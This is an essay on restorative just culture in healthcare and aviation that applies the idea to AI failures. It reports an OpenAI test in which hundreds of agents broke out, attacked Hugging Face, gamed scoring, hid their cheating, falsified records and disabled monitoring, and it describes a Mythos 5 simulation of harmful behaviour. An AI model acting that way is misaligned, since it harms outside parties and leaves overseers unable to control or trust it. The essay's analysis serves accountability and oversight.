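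Anthropic and AISI published further analyses of that incident together in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have been better at noticing that they were being evaluated.

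Anthropic's simulations can't easily settle this. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of the September verdict. They can judge whether the model's reasoning looks biased and whether a careful person would have stopped. Repeating the reruns would also require access to Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards.

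## Restorative just culture: how it works and what it has achieved

An organization that asks which label an act deserves usually wants to know what penalty should follow. A restorative just culture starts from the harm instead. Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture Checklist*, contrasts its questions with those of a conventional, "retributive" just culture:

| Retributive | Restorative |
|---|---|
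| Which rule did someone break? | Who is hurt? |
| How bad was the breach? | What do they need? |
| What should the consequences be? | Whose obligation is it to meet that need? |

The people hurt can include the nurse or pilot involved in an accident, whom safety researchers call the "second victim". A patient may need information and compensation, while the nurse may need psychological support and a way back to work. Accountability here means explaining what happened and agreeing on what each person will do next. It can extend to managers who were not present at the accident.

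In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter from the third edition of *Just Culture*, Dekker distinguishes retribution from vengeance because retribution has limits and targets the act rather than the person. He also thinks an organization can combine retributive and restorative approaches.

### What happens after an incident

*Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences* (Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure at a public mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast. Suppose a patient attempts suicide two days after the service sends her home. Within a day or two, a clinician apologizes to the family, asks for their account and answers their questions. Trained colleagues offer support to the staff who treated her. At a weekly meeting, managers decide whether the incident needs a formal review.

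The review team includes some of the staff who treated the patient. It asks the family what they understood, what worries them and what they would change. It builds a timeline of the care staff actually gave, including what they did well. The service's leaders comment on the findings, and the team agrees on actions, each with a deadline and one person responsible. Finally, the service goes through the results with the family.

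Practice fell short of this in the first year. The service recorded asking for the views of patients or families in only 11 of 19 reviews, and held a formal meeting about the results in eight. At that time it offered the meeting only after the most serious incidents. Nearly all the recommendations had a plan to check whether staff had carried them out, but only 23 per cent had one to check whether they worked.

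Some restorative processes also bring everyone affected into one room. In *Humanizing harm*, Wailling, Kooijman and colleagues (2022) explain that participants tell their own stories and that the process can change as new needs emerge. They find "tentative evidence" that most people feel validated when they can choose how, to whom and how often they tell their story.

A simpler conversation may sometimes be enough. *Restorative Just Culture* (Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker, 2024) describes a Dutch hospital where an infant with several congenital conditions died after surgery. The parents found the hospital's explanations inadequate and threatened to sue. The hospital arranged for them to talk to a retired surgeon with no connection to it, who explained in plain language how fragile their child's health had been. The parents were then able to accept the death and begin to grieve. The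 surgical team did not take part, so this case is stronger evidence for a clear, independent explanation than for bringing the two sides together.

### Whether punishment reduces reporting

A main argument against retribution is that people who fear punishment stop reporting incidents. The best-known evidence is that reports fell by 50 per cent after Dutch air traffic controllers were prosecuted. On a foggy day in December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Schiphol airport because a tow truck was pulling a Boeing 747 across the runway. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022) recounts that a trainee controller believed the 747 had finished crossing, partly because an assistant had misunderstood where it was. The buttons on a new control panel were also ambiguous. In 2001 a court fined the trainee and the supervisor about $450 each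 and acquitted the assistant. A higher court found all three guilty in 2002 but imposed no sentence.

CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, published by a trade body for air traffic control, gives the number of reported incidents that Dutch air traffic control had caused:

| 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 45 |

Reports fell by 42 per cent, from 45 to 26. With an average of about 36 reports a year, the count would often differ from the average by about six through chance alone, which could explain part of the fall. Controllers may also have caused fewer incidents. Reports were back to 45 by 2004, two years before Dutch law began to protect people who report incidents. LVNL, which employed the controllers, had a reason to publicize the fall, because it was lobbying for that law. LVNL (2024) calls the episode "one of the only reported cases" of its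 kind in air traffic control.

The controllers' own words are better evidence than the counts. The Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) quotes Job Brüggen, LVNL's safety manager, who recalled them saying, "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket." The prosecutor in the case, Astrid Nienhuis, still thought the prosecution had been necessary, because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out. The prosecution probably discouraged reporting for two or three years, but there is no sign that it halved reporting permanently. In *Just Culture: Learning or Punishing?* (2019), Brüggen considered it legitimate to assume that Swiss controllers have also reported less since a court convicted one of them, but he gave no figures.

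Reporting can also improve without restorative practice. *From blame to learning* evaluated a conventional just culture course for head nurses, which included how to distinguish between types of error. Their average knowledge score rose from 61.0 to 88.5, and their nurses reported errors more often afterwards. McKay, Innes and Hope (2025) reviewed 23 studies of both kinds of just culture in health care and linked more reporting to non-punitive reporting systems, training and committed leaders. A hospital might therefore get most of the extra reports simply by punishing people less.

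### Mersey Care

Mersey Care, an NHS trust based around Liverpool with about 8,000 staff, introduced its restorative programme in 2016. It held conversations with everyone involved in an incident instead of investigating supposed offenders. It also removed judgmental language from its policies and stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat.

Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, compared the trust before and after the change, without a control group. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two units fell from 66 to 37, and reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year. Suspending fewer people was part of the programme, so the fall in cases is partly the change itself rather than an effect of it. The rise in reports covers 2014 to 2017, including time before the programme. Kaur and colleagues also had to assume that the true number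 of incidents stayed about the same.

Kaur and colleagues estimated the economic benefit at £2.5 million, mostly from lower salary costs. After corrections for inflation and acquisitions, salaries cost £157 million in each of the two years before the programme, £143 million in the next year and £154 million in the year after that. Most of the saving had disappeared by the second year. They credited the programme with half of the savings they found and called this share conservative, but they had no way of measuring the actual share. In a later chapter, de Boer and Kaptein describe the evidence of economic benefits as anecdotal.

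Several of the authors had a stake in the result. Two were the trust's chief executive and workforce director, and a third was Dekker, whose ideas the trust had adopted. The researchers from outside the trust said they had no part in introducing the programme, but they interviewed mostly managers. Northumbria University, one of de Boer's employers, has since worked with Mersey Care to create a course on the method.

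### The Gold Coast service

Turner and colleagues surveyed about 300 staff in 2017 and again in 2019, roughly half the workforce each time. The share who feared disciplinary action after an incident fell from 34.9 to 27.3 per cent, and the share who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly rose from 25.3 to 40.3 per cent.

The average review produced 3.9 recommendations, up from 1.9. Auditors rated 61.3 per cent of the new recommendations as weak, compared with 73.2 per cent before. Weak recommendations, such as adding a rule or a warning, rely on individual behaviour.

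This study had no control group either, and the mix of incidents had changed. Suicides made up 34 of the 39 incidents before the new procedure but 8 of the 19 afterwards, when the service began to review more suicide attempts and other events. Staff may find it easier to suggest improvements after an attempt, when the patient can say what would have helped. Turner and colleagues didn't measure what families thought of the process or whether patients came to less harm. Twelve of the 13 authors belonged to the service, and the other was Dekker.

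Surveys like these are also a poor substitute for data on harm. Boskeljon-Horst finds little evidence that assessments of an organization's safety culture predict how prone it is to accidents.

### The Royal Netherlands Air Force

The Dutch studies reach less optimistic conclusions, although their authors also had a stake. *Learning from the complexities of fostering a restorative just culture in practice* (Boskeljon-Horst, Snoek and van Baarle, 2023) examines a "safety standdown", a day on which a squadron cancels its flights to discuss safety. A pilot's judgement calls had led the commander to doubt the pilot's abilities. The commander accepted the pilot's explanation and gave no official warning, but colleagues gossiped about the pilot for months. At the standdown, the pilot apologized for betraying their trust and promised to do everything possible to keep them safe. They responded with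 understanding.

Even this success was incomplete. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues (2024) attribute this partly to the punitive organization around the squadron. Leaders had to choose between responding restoratively and protecting their careers, because their superiors expected them to be decisive.

That paper compares seven cases, and some went badly. In one, a supervisor ordered a worker to send dangerous goods by air without proper packing or labels, although the worker objected six times. Inspectors then gave the worker 15 fines of up to €1,500 each. The authorities later cancelled the fines, but the worker burned out and left the profession.

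The authors had themselves observed or facilitated the aftermath of the cases, none of which had a comparison group. Boskeljon-Horst and van Baarle lead a programme on just culture at the Netherlands Defence Academy (Boskeljon-Horst, van Baarle and Snoek, 2024). In the acknowledgements of *The Bogeyman Unveiled* (2023), a doctoral thesis that Dekker co-supervised, Boskeljon-Horst describes introducing Dekker's ideas to the air force as a personal mission. The authors' involvement gives their reports of failure more weight than their reports of success.

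A newer review, *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, covers many kinds of support for staff, including the Gold Coast programme. It finds that satisfaction and awareness of the support improved more consistently than objectively verified outcomes. Staff probably feel better treated under these programmes, which is a good reason to have them, but nobody yet knows whether patients are safer. Mersey Care, which has more than 80 sites, could have tested this by introducing its programme first at some sites chosen at random.

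### Objections

Some victims want punishment and may see a conversation as letting the guilty off. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues acknowledge that a process without punishment can look "not morally serious", but reply that an organization can respond restoratively while a prosecution goes ahead. However, a nurse facing trial would be unwise to speak freely at a meeting if prosecutors could use what was said. The Dutch parents show that people who threaten legal action sometimes want answers more than a penalty. Only the victims can say which they want, and Turner and colleagues did not systematically ask them.

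Restorative practice also seems badly suited to people who cause harm on purpose or keep breaking their promises. A doctor who never washes their hands could attend a meeting, apologize, agree to change and carry on as before. A defender could reply that the agreement makes the next step fairer, because the doctor has heard from patients, had a chance to explain what made compliance hard, and accepted a specific obligation. But if the doctor still doesn't comply, the hospital needs some sanction, and the restorative questions don't specify one.

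Victims may feel pressure to forgive. Dekker's guidance accepts that some will be unwilling or unable to, and that people may go their separate ways. Yet the checklist has a section headed "Ready to forgive?" and lists the first victim's willingness to take part under obligations. A grieving family could easily conclude that it was failing an obligation by staying away. The checklist also makes returning the practitioner to work one of its four goals, so the family may find that the organization has already decided what a good result is. It would be better to leave forgiveness off the form and decide about the practitioner's job after hearing everyone.

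Restorative meetings don't remove differences in power. In another of the Dutch cases, flight crews who had complained for years about fatigue faced threats to their careers if they didn't drop the matter. People in that position have good reason to doubt an invitation to speak openly. A European airline addresses this with written rules, agreed beforehand with the crew or its union, for the sessions in which crews replay a difficult flight. Someone from an independent department hosts the session, a referee checks that everyone follows the rules, and the crew can ask others to leave before disclosing something sensitive.

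The airline also promises not to start a disciplinary process or a safety investigation afterwards. This protects the crew well, but it could leave passengers at risk if a pilot disclosed something dangerous. Patients' families have no union to negotiate such rules for them, and the hospital usually runs the process itself.

### Whether the line disappears

The organizations that have adopted restorative practice still draw a culpability line, although Dekker objects that "there really is no line", only people who draw it. At Mersey Care, somebody has to judge whether there is enough evidence of a threat to justify suspending an employee. *The last resort*, a paper about a Welsh health board that tries to avoid disciplinary investigations, still reserves them for "intentional, malicious and criminal" conduct. Dutch law protects people who report incidents except in cases of intent or gross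 negligence.

These organizations now treat less conduct as culpable, which matters a great deal to the people who would otherwise have been blamed. LVNL reported in 2024 that prosecutors had brought no cases in commercial aviation for more than ten years. The organizations also make fewer decisions about culpability that hindsight and self-interest could distort.

Sometimes the outcome depends more on how the person behaves afterwards than on the act itself. The Dutch prosecutors describe a private pilot who flew straight towards a gliding airfield and nearly hit a glider. The pilot insisted that he had broken no rules, and they settled the case for €1,000. Another pilot had not reported a near-collision, and the prosecutors considered his flying grossly negligent. But he was willing to talk to the other pilot involved, so they dropped the case on condition that he shared the lessons with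 his flying club.

This may be reasonable, since a pilot who is willing to learn may be less likely to repeat the error. But it puts a pilot who sincerely believes he did nothing wrong at a disadvantage compared with one who knows what prosecutors like to hear. Prosecutors have to judge the pilot's state of mind to tell genuine remorse from a good performance, and that is no easier than judging negligence.

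## Accountability after AI failures

The Dutch pilot who had not reported a near-collision could talk to the other pilot and share the lessons with his flying club. When an AI agent does damage, its run has usually ended before anyone asks about it. Someone can restart the model and ask for an explanation, but the answer may not describe what caused the action. Forward-looking accountability requires explaining a failure and changing what led to it, so people have to do both for the model.

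### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. We normally hold the operator responsible if a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Both rules assume that the person had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory weaken this control, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machines will do.

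Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and that a machine can't learn by trial and error without making errors. Matthias thinks that blaming anyone would be unjust and that giving up such machines is unrealistic. The responsibility gap is the set of cases in which nobody had enough control over the machine to answer for what it did.

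This argument works for a single decision by the lift but not for the manufacturer's choice to sell it. The manufacturer couldn't have known that this executive would miss this meeting, but it could have expected a learning lift to strand somebody eventually and set a maximum waiting time. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers. Drug companies can't predict which patient will react badly to a medicine either, but we still expect them to test it and report side effects.

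Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame, people may be unable to explain their own part in what happened, citizens may be unable to get an explanation from the authorities, and the people who build or use a system may not recognize their duty to prevent harm. Only the first gap concerns blame. We can reduce the others by assigning duties in advance. A developer can test and monitor its model and explain how it trained the model. A deployer, the organization that puts an agent to work, controls what the agent can access. A regulator can require both to report failures and can check their reports.

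When several parties share duties, each may rely on another's check. Each duty therefore has to be specific enough that an outsider can tell who neglected it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of agents that attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They obtained passwords, some private data and four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day linked it to a break-in that Hugging Face had already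 made public.

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had posted a list of 13 matters to explore. Within a week, OpenAI agreed to let Greenblatt investigate with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

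The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that had concluded it was allowed. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering, although it was working alongside agents that were hacking into other people's computers. If this written reasoning is reliable, the agents were misaligned in the narrow sense. The finding comes from software that searched between 10 and 30 transcripts, so it doesn't show that all 700 agents understood the attack was outside their task.

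Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were more interested in how OpenAI scored the test than in stealing its solutions, the motive given in early reports. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring for about 60 per cent and solutions or attempts for about 30 per cent. It also found that 25 were following another agent's assignment and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

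### Hiding from a check that did not exist

The agents cared about the scoring because they wanted to hide their cheating. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. OpenAI's scoring program checked only the answers, so submitting these would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had found its answer the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen its answer "poisoned". The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their efforts to defeat a check that did not exist. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small, obvious tests.

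New-view writers would expect people who fear a penalty to hide what they have done. Adrianne LaNeave sees this pattern in the agents' behaviour and suggests that hiding may be useful to any capable agent that expects to be judged, or that the models may have learned it from human stories about cover-ups. LaNeave proposes telling agents exactly what the scorer can see and what will happen if they admit to cheating. If the agents still imagine penalties about as often, unclear rules were probably not the main cause.

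However, the Dutch air traffic controllers who stopped reporting incidents were keeping quiet about honest errors, while the agents were hiding deliberate cheating. If OpenAI had told the agents that nobody would check their methods, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would probably have submitted the answers and received full marks for cheating. In training, those marks would have taught them to cheat again.

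A way to give up without penalty would probably have helped more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the lack of a safe exit from difficult tasks as one cause. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Once Anthropic's research model had an approved way to end a broken task, it stopped every time.

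The agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, but the investigators' search of all the transcripts found none that tried to alert a human to what was happening, and at most six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others wrote that they had no user to tell. If a hospital had no way to report incidents, we wouldn't accuse its nurses of a cover-up, though we might expect them to look for someone to tell, which these agents didn't do.

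### Penalties in training

In 2025, researchers found that penalizing a model for visibly bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning and continue the bad behaviour. Researchers later found that penalizing only the final output can also make the reasoning less revealing.

The Hugging Face transcripts provide a hint from outside the laboratory. The agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their chains of thought, which a scorer reading the full transcript would also have seen. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that nobody scores their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues think this is possible but also suggest that the agents got the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

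A developer can't train a model without penalties, because training works by scoring some behaviour above other behaviour. But it can separate the penalty for an action from the reward for admitting it. In December 2025, OpenAI described an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 wrote a confession after each answer. OpenAI scored the confession only for honesty, so admitting that it had broken an instruction did not lower the model's score for the answer. The model often confessed when it had misbehaved. This resembles a hospital that does not use a nurse's incident report against them but can still act on evidence from elsewhere.

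### What the investigators could see

Shortly before the investigation began, METR had called for AI companies to keep a record of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The access OpenAI gave was generous by the industry's standards, but it fell well short of METR's proposal:

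| What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | The investigators could not run the main one |
| Read complete transcripts | They received about 1,300, most with small parts missing |
| Interview staff | They spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for causes | OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave this out |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | They spent six days at OpenAI |

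OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out similar behaviour in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The published findings therefore describe the agents in great detail but contain hardly anything about the managers. The Erebus inquiry had a similar imbalance in its evidence, with a recording of the pilots but few documents from the airline's offices.

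OpenAI could also remove confidential material, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought. The investigators reported that they disclosed in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The investigators could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers, so they could not change the agents' circumstances and see whether the attack still happened. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, analyse them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators caught this, but could not rule out that the model had misled them elsewhere.

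The investigators also acknowledged that harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Official accident investigators face less of this pressure than invited ones because they don't need an invitation.

OpenAI's technical report covers some of what the investigators had to leave out. OpenAI says an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later, before the leaders of incident response understood the significance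 of the messages.

It would be more useful to investigate why what one team saw in May had not reached the people who needed to know it in July than to blame whoever was on call on 27 June. Blaming that person would be easy, but it could make them a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for the whole company. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

The technical report also states that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have detected the attack. This weakens any claim that the incident fell into a responsibility gap. OpenAI could not have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face, but it had the means to notice and stop them. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack, but raises the concern that OpenAI confuses catching bad behaviour with making its models less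 misaligned.

### Which restorative steps carry over

Dekker's restorative questions about harm, needs and obligations still make sense when the actor is a model. The attack harmed Hugging Face, people whose passwords the agents used, and a customer of the cloud company Modal whose computing environment the agents took over. They needed to know what the agents had accessed, and help securing their systems and paying for repairs. The obligations belonged mainly to OpenAI, which could tell the victims what it knew, compensate them and change how it runs its tests.

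The role of remorse in human accountability doesn't extend to AI models. A model can write an apology on request, but the apology is no reason to expect better behaviour unless the developer has changed something. Developers can also retrain a model without needing it to feel remorse. The engineers who ran the test, however, may feel guilty and need support, like a nurse who has harmed a patient.

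Reintegration doesn't apply well to AI either. A hospital tries to help a nurse return to work partly because she has a career and a life outside it. Whether a developer should use a model again depends on whether tests and safeguards show it is safe, not on whether the model has made amends. But restorative practice also keeps people involved because they can help explain what happened. OpenAI protected the public by locking the model away, but it lost its best source of evidence. It could have kept that evidence and still protected the public by letting the investigators run the model in a secure environment.

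### Reporting duties

Many software companies review failures without assigning individual blame, as Anthropic said it did after its own incidents. These reviews are voluntary, and the company decides what to publish. Lawmakers have begun to require some reports. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

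California's definition could miss warnings. It counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The attack might qualify under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers to get round controls. However, that provision excludes tests designed to elicit such deception and requires evidence that the deception increases the risk of catastrophe. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near-collisions, which can reveal a danger before it kills anyone.

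### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and describes the attack on Hugging Face as "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents.

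The case doesn't depend on whether the agents made a mistake or were misaligned. OpenAI could have been careless either way, and misaligned agents make careful testing more important.

Hindsight makes events seem more foreseeable than they were, so the court should consider what OpenAI knew when it restarted the tests on 7 July. It knew that agents had recently taken control of an internal system, so it could have foreseen another attempt to break out. An attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents was much less foreseeable, especially as OpenAI had just fixed the flaws it knew about.

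According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That suggests the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. In 1932, Learned Hand, the judge behind the negligence formula, held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios. Most tugs did not have them, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

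The suit could also lead other companies to publish less, because Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's own report that agents had disabled some of its monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But he is suing partly because OpenAI disclosed too little, so secrecy also carries a legal risk.

### Whether "no blame" would excuse companies

Just culture was designed to protect nurses and pilots, who have little power over the systems they work in. An AI company designs the system, profits from working quickly and controls most of the evidence. If it can describe every failure as a chance to learn, it may never have to pay for one. Matthias observes that society bears the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. If OpenAI's test were treated as nobody's fault, Hugging Face and the public would bear its cost.

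Defenders of just culture can reply that it should protect people, not companies. An engineer who reports a dangerous test should not fear dismissal, but the company should still have to repair the damage, whether or not anyone deserves punishment. Legislators could make developers pay for any harm their tests do to outsiders, even when the developers have been careful. This would also deal with the financial side of the responsibility gap, because victims could be compensated without proving that anyone could have predicted what the agents did.

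Liability still gives companies a reason to hide incidents, so hiding one has to cost more than reporting it. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in damages and lost business, and that a hidden incident has a 20 per cent chance of coming out. The company would save money by hiding it unless the extra penalty for doing so exceeded $40 million:

0.20 × ($10 million + $40 million) = $10 million

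California's reporting law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which would be far too little in this example. Hiding an incident is riskier when the victim is outside the company, as OpenAI found when Hugging Face detected the break-in first. Incidents that stay inside a company are easier to hide, so regulators would have to find them through inspections or protected reports from employees.

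American aviation law offers a way to combine liability with candour. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash, but nobody can use its conclusions about the cause in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue and use the facts its investigators collected. An investigator of AI failures with similar powers could ask about a company's managers and safeguards as well as its AI agents, and would not depend on the company's goodwill for future access.
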